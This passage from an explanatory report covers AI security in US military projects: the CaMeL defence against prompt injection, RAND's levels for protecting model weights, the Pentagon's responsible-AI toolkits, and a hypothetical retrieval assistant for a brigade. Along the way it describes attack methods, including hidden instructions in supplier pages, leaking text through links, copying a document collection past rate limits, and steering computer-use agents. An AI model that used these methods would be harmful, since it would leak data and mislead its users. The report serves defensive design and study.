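The headquarters assistant could combine these measures. The model that reads the overnight reports would be unable to send anything. A separate program would deliver its summary to a fixed list of officers, and a request to move a drone would need approval from a named officer, who would see the proposed route and the report that prompted the request. The hidden instruction about the bridge would still reach the model and could distort the summary, but it could not by itself send the night's reports to an outside address or move a drone.

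Such a design works because the assistant's job is narrow. Many useful agents must read untrusted material and then act on it, so their designers must also separate trusted commands from untrusted data. The agencies recommend ranking the operator's instructions above other text and filtering inputs, but expect input controls to reduce the risk only partially.

### CaMeL, a design that separates commands from data

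Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich went further in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, leaves the language model as easy to deceive as before and surrounds it with ordinary software that enforces the separation. Suppose an officer asks an assistant to find the liaison officer's address in the duty log and send her the road report. An ordinary agent reads the log, and a line hidden there can tell it to send other files as well. CaMeL handles the request differently:

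1. A planning model sees only the officer's request, and never the log or the report. It writes a short program: open the log, find the address, open the report, send the report to the address.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. Since the planner wrote the program before anyone opened the log, text in the log cannot add a step to it.
3. To find the address in a page of free text, the interpreter calls a second model. This model reads the untrusted page but has no tools, and can only return a value in the form the program expects, in this case an address.
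4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each action that could do harm, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy that people have written. If the policy does not allow this report to go to this address, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the officer.

The labels are necessary because the values can be unsafe even when the sequence of steps is fixed. A hidden line in the log can cause the second model to return the enemy's address instead of the liaison officer's. The program would then send the report to the enemy unless the policy stopped it.

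Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking and travel while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. In the revised version of their paper, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84 percent. The first version had reported 67 percent for CaMeL. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended system, making it slower and more expensive to run.

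An average loss of seven percentage points is modest in return for a guarantee, but the system handles one kind of task badly. When an officer writes "do what the brigade asks in this message", the planner cannot make a plan because it is not allowed to read the message. Somebody must also write the policies. If they are too strict, the system asks for permission so often that the officer stops reading the questions, and if they are too loose, the interpreter will carry out harmful actions that they permit.

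Later work has applied the same idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where planning ahead is harder because the agent has to look at each screen to know what to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues had a trusted planner write a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before the agent saw any untrusted content. On a standard test of computer use, their design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models, so performance fell much more than on AgentDojo. They also found that an attacker can still change what appears on the screen to steer the agent into a branch written for another situation, so that legitimate steps produce the outcome the attacker wants.

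The "provable" guarantee covers the interpreter, which is conventional code that engineers can inspect, and it holds only for the policies they have given it. It does not cover whether the models inside the system will answer correctly, so it is consistent with the lack of security proofs for machine learning.

### Protecting the weights

An architecture that restrains a model cannot restrain a stolen copy that a thief runs elsewhere. The usual framework for assessing protection against theft comes from RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw, and defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop.

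| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for an easy opportunity | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber force on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

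Defining security levels by attacker requires an organisation to say whom it expects to resist, which is a more specific commitment than a general promise of "strong security". Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights in a few closely guarded systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces through which the model answers queries. They judged that SL5 was not achievable at the time and that AI companies would need help from national-security agencies to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a group of specialists, has since been working on a standard for that level.

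The budgets date from 2024, before AI agents became good at finding software flaws. If a small team with good agents can now do what once took a hundred specialists, an SL3 attacker may be able to attempt an SL4 operation, and the danger is greater than the dollar figures suggest.

Armed forces cannot easily follow the advice to keep few copies of a model's weights. Drones, vehicles and forward headquarters that might lose their connection need their own copy of the model, and an enemy who captures one can examine the hardware at leisure. Designers can encrypt the weights and put a smaller, less valuable model on equipment that might be captured, but a captured drone will still be less secure than a guarded data centre. When designers write a threat model for such equipment, they should assume that the enemy will eventually have the weights.

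### Objections to the approach

The guidance is voluntary. NIST invites organisations to use as many or as few suggestions from its overlays as apply to them, so a hurried project can choose the easiest ones. Even so, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks NIST's profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and people suing over a breach. The firm sells compliance advice, which gives it a reason to expect this, but lawyers do commonly cite published guidance when they argue about what a careful company would have done. The threat of a lawsuit would put little pressure on a classified military project, because outsiders rarely learn enough about such projects to sue.

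It is also hard to tell whether anyone has followed the guidance well. An inspector can check whether a developer published a hash of a model file, but NCSC and CISA ask for "appropriate" restrictions on a model's actions, and two inspectors might reasonably disagree about what is appropriate. Tests do not settle the question either. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agents and their architectures "nearly impossible". Small changes in wording can alter a test's result, and few tests reproduce the conditions of real use.

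A more fundamental objection is that no known method makes a model robust to every input, so developers are building careful procedures around a component that will fail on some inputs.

The strongest argument for limiting what a deceived model can do is that it does not require the model to be robust. Such limits also make persistence much less useful to an attacker. When the model is the only defence, repeated attempts make success more likely, as they did in Gray Swan's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. If the model has no connection to the outside world, the hundredth attempt to make it send a file outside fails for the same reason as the first. The attacker has to find a flaw in the conventional software or in the policy, and engineers have decades of experience looking for such flaws. Limiting access also helps with the problem of validation, because a team that cannot predict how a model will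 behave can still verify that it holds no credentials for the drone network.

The answer is convincing for harmful actions and much weaker for harmful judgements. CaMeL does not stop a hidden instruction from making a summary leave out the bridge, because the officer asked for a summary and a policy on sending files does not cover what the summary omits. Restricting permissions does not protect the ship classifier either, since it only needs permission to label pictures, and the damage comes from the wrong label when the painted deck makes it mislabel a ship. A designer can still limit how much depends on that label, for example by requiring a radar track or a second classifier with different training data before analysts clear a vessel. But this means paying for two independent sources, and people often buy a classifier because they do not have enough analysts or sensors to check everything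 twice.

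## How does the Pentagon turn its ethical principles into project work?

The Pentagon started from five ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in a memorandum in February 2020, whereas cybersecurity agencies start from known attacks and work out what protections a system needs. One Pentagon office published worksheets for its own projects in November 2021, and a toolkit for the whole department followed two years later.

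### The five principles

CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the online guide for project teams, states that the Pentagon was the first military to adopt ethical principles for AI. The principles build on rules the forces already followed, including the Constitution, the law of war and Title 10, the part of the US Code that governs the armed forces. They also apply outside combat, so they cover a program that schedules aircraft maintenance as much as one that helps find targets.

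| Principle | What the Pentagon commits itself to | Bearing on security |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI | Indirect: somebody has a duty to question a suspicious output |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Indirect: a check for bias may expose poisoned data |
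| Traceable | The relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources, design and documentation | Records of where data came from help investigators trace tampering |
| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service | Direct: security is part of the definition |
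| Governable | Engineers build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate | Direct: operators can stop a system that an attacker has compromised |

"Reliable" is the only principle that mentions security by name, and it limits testing to a system's defined uses. The hypothetical ship classifier's defined use is labelling vessels in pictures. That includes pictures of the smuggler's painted deck, so testers should test the classifier on painted decks. The headquarters that used a desert-trained classifier in a city had gone outside the defined use, so earlier test results were of little use there.

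The Pentagon's "governable" principle requires a way to deactivate an AI system, which matters most when efforts to prevent an attack have failed. But it is of little use against an attack that operators don't notice. A backdoor, for example, causes no visible misbehaviour until it is triggered, so operators have no reason to deactivate the system before then.

None of these definitions gives an engineer a task or a numerical target. Jared Dunnmon told Federal News Network that there was "a wide gap" between stating the principles and turning them into concrete actions on a particular programme. He was then a technical director at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that awards prototype contracts to commercial technology companies.

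### Tenets, worksheets and the Pathway

The Deputy Secretary of Defense issued the next document in May 2021. According to GAO, this memorandum reaffirmed the principles and added six "foundational tenets". The principles describe what military AI should be like, whereas the tenets describe what the department has to do to get it. Brooks, in *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit*, a set of slides from the Pentagon's lead scientist for responsible-AI tools, sums them up:

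- Governance: modernise the structures for continuous oversight.
- Warfighter trust: give users justified confidence through training and testing.
- Product and acquisition life cycle: find and reduce risks from start to finish.
- Requirements validation: make sure that systems match operational needs.
- Responsible AI ecosystem: promote a shared understanding at home and abroad.
- Workforce: build, train, equip and keep the staff to do all this.

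The Defense Innovation Unit began applying the principles to its contracts in March 2020, a month after they appeared, and published its *Responsible AI Guidelines* on 15 November 2021. Vergun reported in *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* that the unit meant them for its own prototyping and acquisition programmes. The guidelines divide a project into planning, development and deployment, and each phase has a worksheet of questions for the company, the programme manager and the military customer. MeriTalk noted that the questions include who the technology might harm and how. A spokesperson for the unit told the news site VentureBeat, in *AI Weekly Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies* (2021), that the guidelines were "highly prescriptive and rooted in action", unlike most ethics guidelines.

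The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes how eleven companies tried the worksheets in 2022. A worksheet took roughly two to six hours per stage, depending on the project's risks. One company did not want to explain how it checked for unintended bias, because the answer might reveal something about its algorithm. The unit promised confidentiality and asked for the metrics the company used, since it did not need the source code. Other companies were unsure whether the guidelines were law and brought in their lawyers. The unit concluded that the worksheet work should appear in a contract's statement of work, which sets out what the supplier will do, so that companies can plan and price it. It also wanted a short screening test, because projects with very different risks were all going through the same process.

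In June 2022 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which extended the effort to the whole department. The Pathway has 64 lines of effort, grouped under the six tenets. Each is a piece of work assigned to a named office or organisation. Much of the work falls to the military services and defence agencies, which the Pentagon calls components. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first lines of effort completed was for each component to appoint or hire a responsible-AI lead. Staffing has remained difficult.

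### The RAI Toolkit and its SHIELD assessment

CDAO released the RAI Toolkit on 14 November 2023 as a "voluntary process" and a key product of the Pathway. Its developers read the principles clause by clause, listed the kinds of tool each clause would require, and surveyed existing tools and frameworks. A clause with no matching tool was a gap to fill. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists sources including the Defense Innovation Unit's worksheets, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and IEEE 7000, an engineering standard for dealing with ethical concerns during design.

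The toolkit consists mainly of a long series of questions and a database of more than 70 tools that help a team answer them. Most of the tools in the first version were open-source software. CDAO warns that it does not endorse them and that staff must still get the normal approval before installing one. The warning is sensible, because a downloaded program for detecting bias adds another supplier to the supply chain and will probably have access to the training data.

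A team can filter the questions by role, so that a data scientist doesn't have to read the ones for lawyers. Each question lists who does the work, who gives final approval, and whom to consult or inform. CDAO marks the most important questions as gates, which a team should deal with before it moves to the next stage. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, call the gates "recommended considerations". Matthew Johnson was the toolkit's chief architect, so this softer reading is probably the intended one. Each project has to decide what counts as passing a gate, including any numerical threshold.

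The questions form an assessment called SHIELD, after the initials of its six steps. CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* sets them out in detail:

1. Set foundations. The team looks up lessons from similar projects, decides which laws and policies apply, and names a senior person who is accountable for the legal, ethical and safety risks. It writes down the limits of the system's intended use and how anyone would recognise that an attacker had compromised it or that a user was misusing it.
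2. Hone operationalizations. The team translates what the users need into technical specifications, assesses the risks and examines the data. It also asks whether AI suits the task at all.
3. Improve and innovate. The team reduces the risks it has found. If it is buying the system, CDAO wants it to negotiate access for auditing the model, to agree who is accountable when something goes wrong, and to budget for monitoring and retraining.
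4. Evaluate progress. CDAO lists adversarial attack, data poisoning, human error and malicious use among the conditions to test for, and suggests red teaming. Operational tests follow, on the hardware the forces will actually use.
5. Log for traceability. The team brings its documentation up to date, sets up a way to report concerns and incidents, and stores what it has learned where later projects can find it.
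6. Detect via continuous monitoring. Once the system is in use, the team watches for falling performance, and for new techniques that could improve it.

Much of this is security by design, but the toolkit only raises the questions and leaves the choice of technical safeguards to others. DoD CIO's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* covers safeguards and tells readers to use it with the toolkit.

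The statement of concern connects the six steps of SHIELD. It is a note of one or two sentences about a risk or an opportunity that the team will track for the rest of the project. The team estimates its impact and likelihood, gives it a priority, and proposes a way to mitigate it. CDAO then asks whether every statement and every mitigation has a method of assessment, with benchmarks for success and failure. The benchmark for failure is the more useful of the two, because a team that has defined failure in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad result. CDAO's short summary of SHIELD puts the writing of these statements in the first step, while its detailed questions put it in the second, after the risk assessment.

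### DAGR, the guide to risk

A SHIELD assessment starts from a risk assessment, and CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* explains how to do one. The guide combines the Pentagon's principles with the seven qualities that NIST's framework lists for trustworthy AI, including safety, security and privacy. How the guide's parts work can be illustrated with a hypothetical algorithm that flags vehicles in drone video so that analysts know where to look.

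According to the guide, risk can change in three ways. It changes over time, as when the vehicle-detection algorithm encounters vehicles that did not exist when the developers collected its training footage. Risk also changes as a system and its surroundings affect each other. Drivers who learn that the algorithm misses trucks under netting will buy netting, which makes the algorithm less accurate. Third, risk passes from one AI system to another that depends on it. If a second program plans convoy routes around the vehicles the algorithm flags, every vehicle the algorithm misses causes an error in the route.

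A team looks for risks by going through six factors, abbreviated as STOPES. CDAO took the political, economic, social and technological factors from a business analysis method and added operations and sustainability. It justified the wider scope partly by citing presidential orders and the Pentagon's decision to treat climate change as a national security priority. The concerns on the right are invented examples for the drone project.

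| Factor | What it covers | A possible concern |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Communities, employment, income, public perceptions | Residents fear that driving at night will make them suspects |
| Technological | Systems that fail, give wrong results or suffer an attack, and the security of suppliers | Poisoned images teach the algorithm to ignore one type of truck |
| Operational | Military operations, law, ethics, reputation, and how people work with the machine | Analysts stop watching video that has no flags |
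| Political | Policy, legislation, international relations | An ally objects to the use of the algorithm over its territory |
| Economic | Funding, labour, market conditions, the performance of suppliers | The only contractor that labels the footage goes bankrupt |
| Sustainability | Environment, energy, human security | Processing every video feed uses too much power at a remote base |

The list's breadth is useful because specialists tend to stop at the second row. But it can also fill a worksheet with unlikely risks, so a team needs a way to decide which to address first. CDAO uses DISARM, which ranks the sources of risk in the order data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation. Data comes first because collecting, cleaning and labelling it well reduces bias and makes the system valid and reliable, and because faults at a lower level undermine the work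 at every level above. CDAO adds that a team must keep each level in mind even after dealing with it.

The research on poisoning supports putting data first, since securing a finished model does not remove a backdoor introduced through its training data. But treating DISARM as a schedule would be a mistake, because security comes third, and a team that waited until then to consider attackers would already have collected its data on unprotected machines from unvetted contractors.

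#### The arithmetic

DAGR also describes how a team should score each risk. The assessors first define minor, modest, major and extreme consequences. They then choose one of four probability bands: very unlikely (up to about 20 percent), unlikely (21 to 50), likely (51 to 80) or very likely (above 80). In CDAO's example, a likely event with extreme consequences scores 12, and the score falls to 4 when a mitigation makes the event very unlikely. These scores are consistent with multiplying the two ratings, each on a scale of 1 to 4.

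For each risk, the team chooses whether to accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid it. The team then scores the remaining risk and adds up the scores within each STOPES factor. The decision maker sets the limits. In CDAO's example, every risk must score below 6, no factor may total more than about 30, and there must be no risk of harm to people or the environment. If a system exceeds the limits, the decision to field it should go to a higher level.

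When one AI system depends on another, it takes on part of the other's risk:

*new total = the system's own total + (strength of the dependency × the other system's remaining total)*

The team calculates this separately for each factor. Suppose the drone algorithm has a remaining technological total of 7, the route planner has 5, and the team judges the planner to be 30 percent dependent on the algorithm. The planner's total becomes 5 + 0.3 × 7 = 7.1. If the algorithm also depends on the planner, the team does the same calculation for the algorithm, possibly with a different percentage.

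The arithmetic makes a team discuss its assumptions, but the numbers look more exact than they are. An event with extreme consequences and a 19 percent chance and a minor nuisance that is almost certain both get a 4. The totals also depend on how many risks the assessors write down, so a thorough team can look worse than a careless one. The team also has to settle what period a probability covers. If an error has a 1 percent chance of occurring on each flight, the chance of at least one such error over 365 independent flights is about 97 percent.

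The scheme works poorly for attacks. A team can use weather records to estimate the chance that fog will confuse the algorithm, but the chance that an enemy will exploit a weakness depends on whether the enemy knows about it, and may jump from the lowest band to the highest in a week. CDAO's point that risk shifts over time allows for this, provided someone keeps rescoring the risks.

### From a principle to a test: vehicles in drone video

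CDAO uses object detection and tracking to show how the "governable" principle can be applied technically, specifically the part about being able to "detect and avoid unintended consequences". According to CDAO, this is done partly with software that estimates whether the system is competent to judge a particular case. One type is out-of-distribution detection, which measures how much a new input differs from the training data. The details and numbers that follow are invented.

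Suppose the developers trained the drone algorithm on footage of desert roads, and the army wants to use it in a region of forests and snow. The team writes a statement of concern: "In scenery unlike the training footage, the algorithm may flag farm vehicles as military ones with high confidence, and analysts may pass on the error." It rates the impact as "major" and the likelihood as "likely", which gives a score of 3 × 3 = 9. To mitigate this, the team proposes an out-of-distribution detector that withholds the algorithm's flags on unfamiliar footage and sends the clip to an analyst to watch unaided.

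CDAO asks teams to turn an operational requirement into a functional one and then into a technical one. For the drone project the chain might run as follows:

- Operational: analysts must know when the algorithm is looking at scenery it was not trained for.
- Functional: the software marks such clips as unfamiliar and withholds its flags.
- Technical: the software marks at least 95 percent of unfamiliar clips and at most 5 percent of familiar ones.

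The technical requirement needs both numbers, because a detector that marked every clip as unfamiliar would meet the first one and be useless. CDAO also asks which kind of error a team would rather have, and the answer affects how many analysts the unit needs. If the unit receives 10,000 clips a day and 1,000 of them show unfamiliar scenery, a detector that barely meets the requirement marks 950 of those and misses 50. It also marks 450 of the 9,000 familiar clips. Analysts then have 1,400 clips to watch unaided, about a third of them unnecessarily. If the unit has enough analysts to watch only 1,000, the team must improve the detector, find more analysts or reconsider the 95 percent requirement.

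For the test, the team gathers 2,000 clips of forest and snow and 2,000 of desert roads, none of which the developers have seen. The detector marks 1,840 of the unfamiliar clips, or 92 percent, and fails the test. The team records the result under the statement of concern. After the developers improve the detector, the team tests it again on new clips, because reusing the old ones would reward the developers for fitting the detector to the test.

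Passing this test would show that the detector copes with unfamiliar scenery, but not that it copes with deception. An enemy would try to make the footage look familiar, and the detector may miss an armoured vehicle disguised as an ordinary truck on an ordinary road. CDAO separates natural disturbances from adversarial ones in its test questions for this reason. The disguise needs its own statement of concern, this time under "reliable", and a requirement such as a minimum detection rate for vehicles camouflaged by a red team.

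Once the detector has passed its test, the team must score the original concern again. If the team now rates a harmful error as unlikely, the score is 2 × 3 = 6, which is too high under CDAO's illustrative rule. If it rates the error as very unlikely, the score is 3, which meets that part of the rule. The test cannot show which rating is right, because it measured how often the detector marks unfamiliar clips, not how often an error would get past the analysts and cause harm during a deployment.

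### Can a project fill in the forms and change nothing?

The toolkit does not prevent a team from setting a low target or accepting a risk. CDAO states that the toolkit has no legal or policy authority, and that the questions in DAGR are neither go/no-go criteria nor an authority to operate. The drone team could have required 60 percent instead of 95, passed its own test at the first attempt and produced an equally complete file. It could also have left the score at 9 and accepted the risk, which is one of the four permitted responses. Under DAGR, the decision would then move to a higher level if the score exceeded the limit, but the decision maker also sets that limit.

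The 2022 trial shows that even a binding obligation to follow the guidelines could realistically end in paperwork. Some companies first gave answers too short for the Defense Innovation Unit to judge whether they were following the guidelines. The unit also wrote that a successful process means only that the team has raised and documented the issues, not that anyone has resolved them. Even if a contract obliged a company to comply, the usual proof of compliance was a completed worksheet that the unit had accepted.

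Monitoring was even weaker. Military customers rarely set aside money to monitor a model after deployment, and many relied on the supplier to monitor itself. The unit knew of no case in which the department had audited an AI system already in use. The toolkit, released a year later, includes questions about whether a project has budgeted for monitoring and secured access for audits, but a team can answer no and still proceed.

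The toolkit's designers reply, in part persuasively, that the decision should stay with the people who know the mission. An office in Washington cannot say how many missed vehicles are tolerable, because the answer differs between a convoy under threat and a survey of road traffic. CDAO therefore makes the decision maker responsible for stating what risk is acceptable, and it expects projects to set their own thresholds at the gates. The Defense Innovation Unit's experience adds another reason for restraint. It wanted companies to disclose vulnerabilities without fearing legal or contractual consequences. If a high score could stop a project, teams would be tempted to leave out their worst concerns or score them low.

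The designers also argue that responsible AI speeds adoption, which gives projects a reason to do the work without being ordered to. Johnson and Hanna describe it as a way to remove barriers and to let commanders and troops concentrate on the mission, knowing that somebody has already reduced the risk of failure. They add that adopting technology too slowly is also a risk. The evidence that responsible AI speeds adoption is thin. The Defense Innovation Unit found that companies with a solid grasp of responsible AI tended to perform better overall, but its sample was only eleven companies, and a competent company would probably do well at both. Johnson and Hanna say that one of the toolkit's priorities is to track the effect on mission success, which suggests that the Pentagon did not yet have that evidence in early 2024.

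A long file may also reassure a commander even if the team hasn't improved the system, and a commander who trusts a weak system will adopt it as quickly as a good one. The designers use the term "justified confidence" to exclude such misplaced trust, but the justification has to come from tests with demanding thresholds, which the toolkit leaves to the project.

The forms have more effect when someone outside the project reads them, because a reviewer with the power to refuse can ask why the team chose 60 percent. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires projects to show that they have plans for consistency with the ethical principles and the Pathway. CDAO suggests using the toolkit to do so, and expects the documents to help in legal reviews and in applications for an authority to operate. But an algorithm that only flags vehicles for analysts may not count as an autonomous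 weapon, and the official who grants an authority to operate is judging security risk, so that official could approve the drone software for the network without asking how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank.

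## What does the Pentagon's generative AI toolkit ask of a project?

Developers cannot list in advance everything that users will ask a generative model, whereas the hypothetical vehicle detector only has to recognise a known set of objects. A generative model can also give different answers to the same question, and some answers present invented facts, known as hallucinations, as confidently as true ones. CDAO therefore released the GenAI Toolkit, a separate version of the RAI Toolkit for generative AI, in December 2024.

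### Task Force Lima and the 2024 memo

The work behind the toolkit began in August 2023, when Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to study how the Pentagon should use generative AI, particularly large language models. Her memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), put CDAO in charge of the task force, which was to evaluate and monitor uses of generative AI across the department and recommend policies to the offices that set them.

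The services didn't wait for its conclusions. The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), issued in June, discouraged commands from banning generative AI and told users to "distrust and verify all outputs". The Marine Corps issued nearly identical instructions that December. One argument against a ban is that people may turn to public chatbots anyway. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) warned that employees could leak sensitive information in their questions to commercial services, and recommended giving them secure alternatives quickly.

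On 12 July 2024 CDAO issued a memo on guidelines and guardrails for governing generative AI, along with a longer technical report. Morgan (2026), a Marine staff sergeant, compared the memo with a training course he was promoting in *EDD Alignment with DoD AI Guidelines & Guardrails*, and described guidelines as best practices and guardrails as requirements. The memo's passage on training reads like a guideline, since it says staff "should consider requiring" users to take courses before they use a tool. Its ban on entering classified, personal or other controlled information into unauthorised tools is a requirement. An inspector can establish whether a soldier pasted a maintenance record into a public chatbot, but would struggle to prove that an officer never considered requiring a course.

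According to Morgan, the memo has seven sections, which cover risk criteria, the choice of task, training data, cybersecurity, traceability, possible harms, and how people work with the machine. It was still in use a year later. *DoDI 5400.19*, a July 2025 Department of Defense instruction on public affairs, required staff to follow it when they check material for release.

CDAO wrote the GenAI Toolkit to put the Guidelines & Guardrails Memo into practice. According to CDAO's launch notice, *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the toolkit keeps the structure and much of the content of the RAI Toolkit. CDAO revised some questions, wrote new ones and added 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI. Projects don't have to use the toolkit, but they must still follow the memo's guardrails.

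### Seven stages and about thirty gates

Suppose an army brigade wants an AI assistant to answer questions from mechanics and supply clerks, such as which filter fits a certain truck or how to pack lithium batteries for a flight. The assistant will search 40,000 pages of manuals, regulations and messages from suppliers. It will pass the most relevant pages to a purchased language model, which will write an answer with a link to each page it used. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model draw on documents that were never in its training data.

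The toolkit's questions cover a project from the first idea to daily use. The first digit of each question's number gives its stage, so question 4.1.4 belongs to the fourth stage.

| Stage | What the team mainly has to settle | In the logistics project |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Which rules and earlier projects are relevant | Some manuals contain controlled information, which rules out public chatbots |
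| 2. Ideation | Who will use the system, for what, and who is accountable | Mechanics and clerks will use it, and a named major answers for it |
| 3. Assessment | What could go wrong, and what the system must therefore be able to do | A wrong part could disable a truck |
| 4. Development or acquisition | How to build or buy the system so that those risks shrink | The brigade negotiates with a model vendor |
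| 5. Testing | Whether the system works, including under attack | Testers misspell part numbers and plant hidden instructions |
| 6. Integration and deployment | Whether it works on the real network with trained users | One depot tries it for a month |
| 7. Use | Whether its performance or its users' habits change | An officer reads a sample of questions every month |

About thirty of the questions are gate items, which CDAO recommends for every project. Teams choose which of the remaining questions fit their project. The DAGR risk guide and the SHIELD assessment from the earlier toolkit provide the method for scoring risks and tracking them from stage to stage.

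### Does the project need generative AI?

Before a team designs anything, CDAO wants it to use the toolkit's prescreening guide to decide whether generative AI is suitable, feasible and advisable for the task. In plain terms, generative AI is suitable if it is good at that kind of work, feasible if the organisation has the means to use it, and advisable if the benefit justifies the risk.

Morgan's course teaches a way to judge suitability, based on a framework by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work. It depends on how long the task takes a person, how likely the AI is to succeed, and how long it takes to check the result. These can be combined in a simple formula:

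*time saved = time by hand − time to ask − time to check − (chance of failure × time by hand)*

Suppose a mechanic needs 12 minutes to find a repair procedure in the manuals. Asking the assistant takes 1 minute and checking the linked page takes 3. One answer in ten is useless and the mechanic has to search by hand anyway, which adds an average of 1.2 minutes. The average saving is 12 − 1 − 3 − 1.2 = 6.8 minutes.

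A clerk can use the supply database to find out within a minute how many filters are in stock. Asking the assistant might take half a minute, but the clerk can only check its answer by looking in the database, so using the assistant wastes time even if it is always right. The brigade should use the database for stock counts and the assistant for questions whose answers are spread through pages of prose.

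Feasibility depends on practical matters, such as whether the manuals exist as searchable text and whether someone has time to keep them up to date. Computing power can also be an obstacle. Task Force Lima found that even the most advanced pilot projects did not have enough.

Advisability is the hardest to judge. If a wrong answer about brakes could kill a driver, the team might make the assistant show the original page for such questions instead of writing an answer. The task force also raised classification by aggregation, in which harmless facts together reveal a secret. Questions about cold-weather lubricants, rail wagons or a certain port's opening hours are not classified individually, but a month of them in one log could reveal where the brigade is going. A team might conclude that the assistant is worth having only if it deletes its logs or protects them separately, although investigators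 need those logs after an attack.

### Item 4.1.4, the security questions

Item 4.1.4 contains most of the security material, covering vendor audits, tampering in open models, input checks, prompt injection, rate limits and the response to data poisoning. CDAO leaves the project to decide what counts as a good answer. A demanding reviewer might want the brigade to provide the evidence described here.

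For the vendor audit, the brigade could provide an outside assessor's report on the exact version of the model it will use and a contract that requires the vendor to give notice before changing that version. A certificate for the vendor's data centre would be much weaker evidence, because a secure data centre can still host a poisoned model. If the vendor refuses to discuss its training data, the team should record that data as unknown.

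The brigade could avoid some of this dependence by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, and running it on its own machines. A reviewer would then expect a record of the hash and sandbox checks from the 2023 guidelines. These checks would not reveal a backdoor learned in training, so the brigade would still have a gap in its knowledge, though a different one.

Input checks apply to the documents as well as to what users type. Suppliers write some of the 40,000 pages, and any of them could contain a hidden instruction. A useful check compares the text of each page as the model will receive it with what a person sees on the screen. This would reveal white text on a white background, for example. The evidence would be a list of the pages that failed and what the team did with them. The check would not catch instructions in visible text or lies.

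In this project, attackers are more likely to plant false information in the documents the assistant searches than to poison its training data. An attacker who cannot reach the training data can still send a message that gives the wrong grade of oil for a gearbox, and the assistant will repeat it with a link to the source. To show that it can respond, the team could plant a false page, wait, and then try to remove it and warn everyone it misled. If users ask 200 questions a day, the page stays in the collection for ten days, and one answer in 200 uses it, ten people will have received bad advice. Good logs would let the team phone those ten people instead of having to warn everyone who asked the 2,000 questions.

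A list of the assistant's permissions is better evidence of protection against prompt injection than a promise that the model resists manipulation. The brigade's assistant can answer and cite but cannot order parts or send messages. It should also be unable to display links to outside addresses, a restriction that is easy to overlook. Prompt injection can cause the model to write confidential text into a web address, and the text leaves the network when the user clicks the link, or earlier if the browser automatically loads a picture from that address.

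Rate limits restrict how many questions an account may ask in a given time. Suppose an intruder with a stolen password wants to copy a whole collection of 40,000 pages, and each answer yields one page. At ten questions a second, this takes 67 minutes. With a limit of 60 questions an hour, it takes almost 28 days, during which somebody may notice. Ten stolen accounts could do it in less than three days, so the team also needs to watch for accounts that behave alike. A rate limit does not protect against a hidden instruction in a supplier's message, because the brigade's own staff ask the questions that trigger it.

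### Robustness, rollback and unintended uses

Item 5.1.3 concerns robustness, meaning how well the assistant handles inputs messier than those its developers used. The brigade could collect 500 real questions with known answers and ask each one twice, first cleanly written and then with spelling mistakes, slang or a missing word. If the assistant answers 470 of the clean questions correctly and 410 of the messy ones, its accuracy falls from 94 to 82 percent. That drop is more useful to the brigade than either figure alone, because tired mechanics will write messy questions. The testers should also mistype some part numbers by a single digit. The assistant should respond by asking the mechanic to check the number, since guessing may send the wrong part.

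Testers can measure resistance to attack in a similar way. If they plant 300 different hidden instructions and none works, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below about 1 percent.

CDAO placed rollback, item 3.1.12, in the assessment stage, before a team has bought anything. The timing is sensible because the contract will determine whether the vendor keeps an old version running after it releases a new one. A rollback exercise would show how long the brigade needs to restore the model, its written instructions and its documents, and whether the old parts still work together. It might also show that the team needs a way to put genuine safety notices back, because returning to the March copy of the manuals removes every notice added since then.

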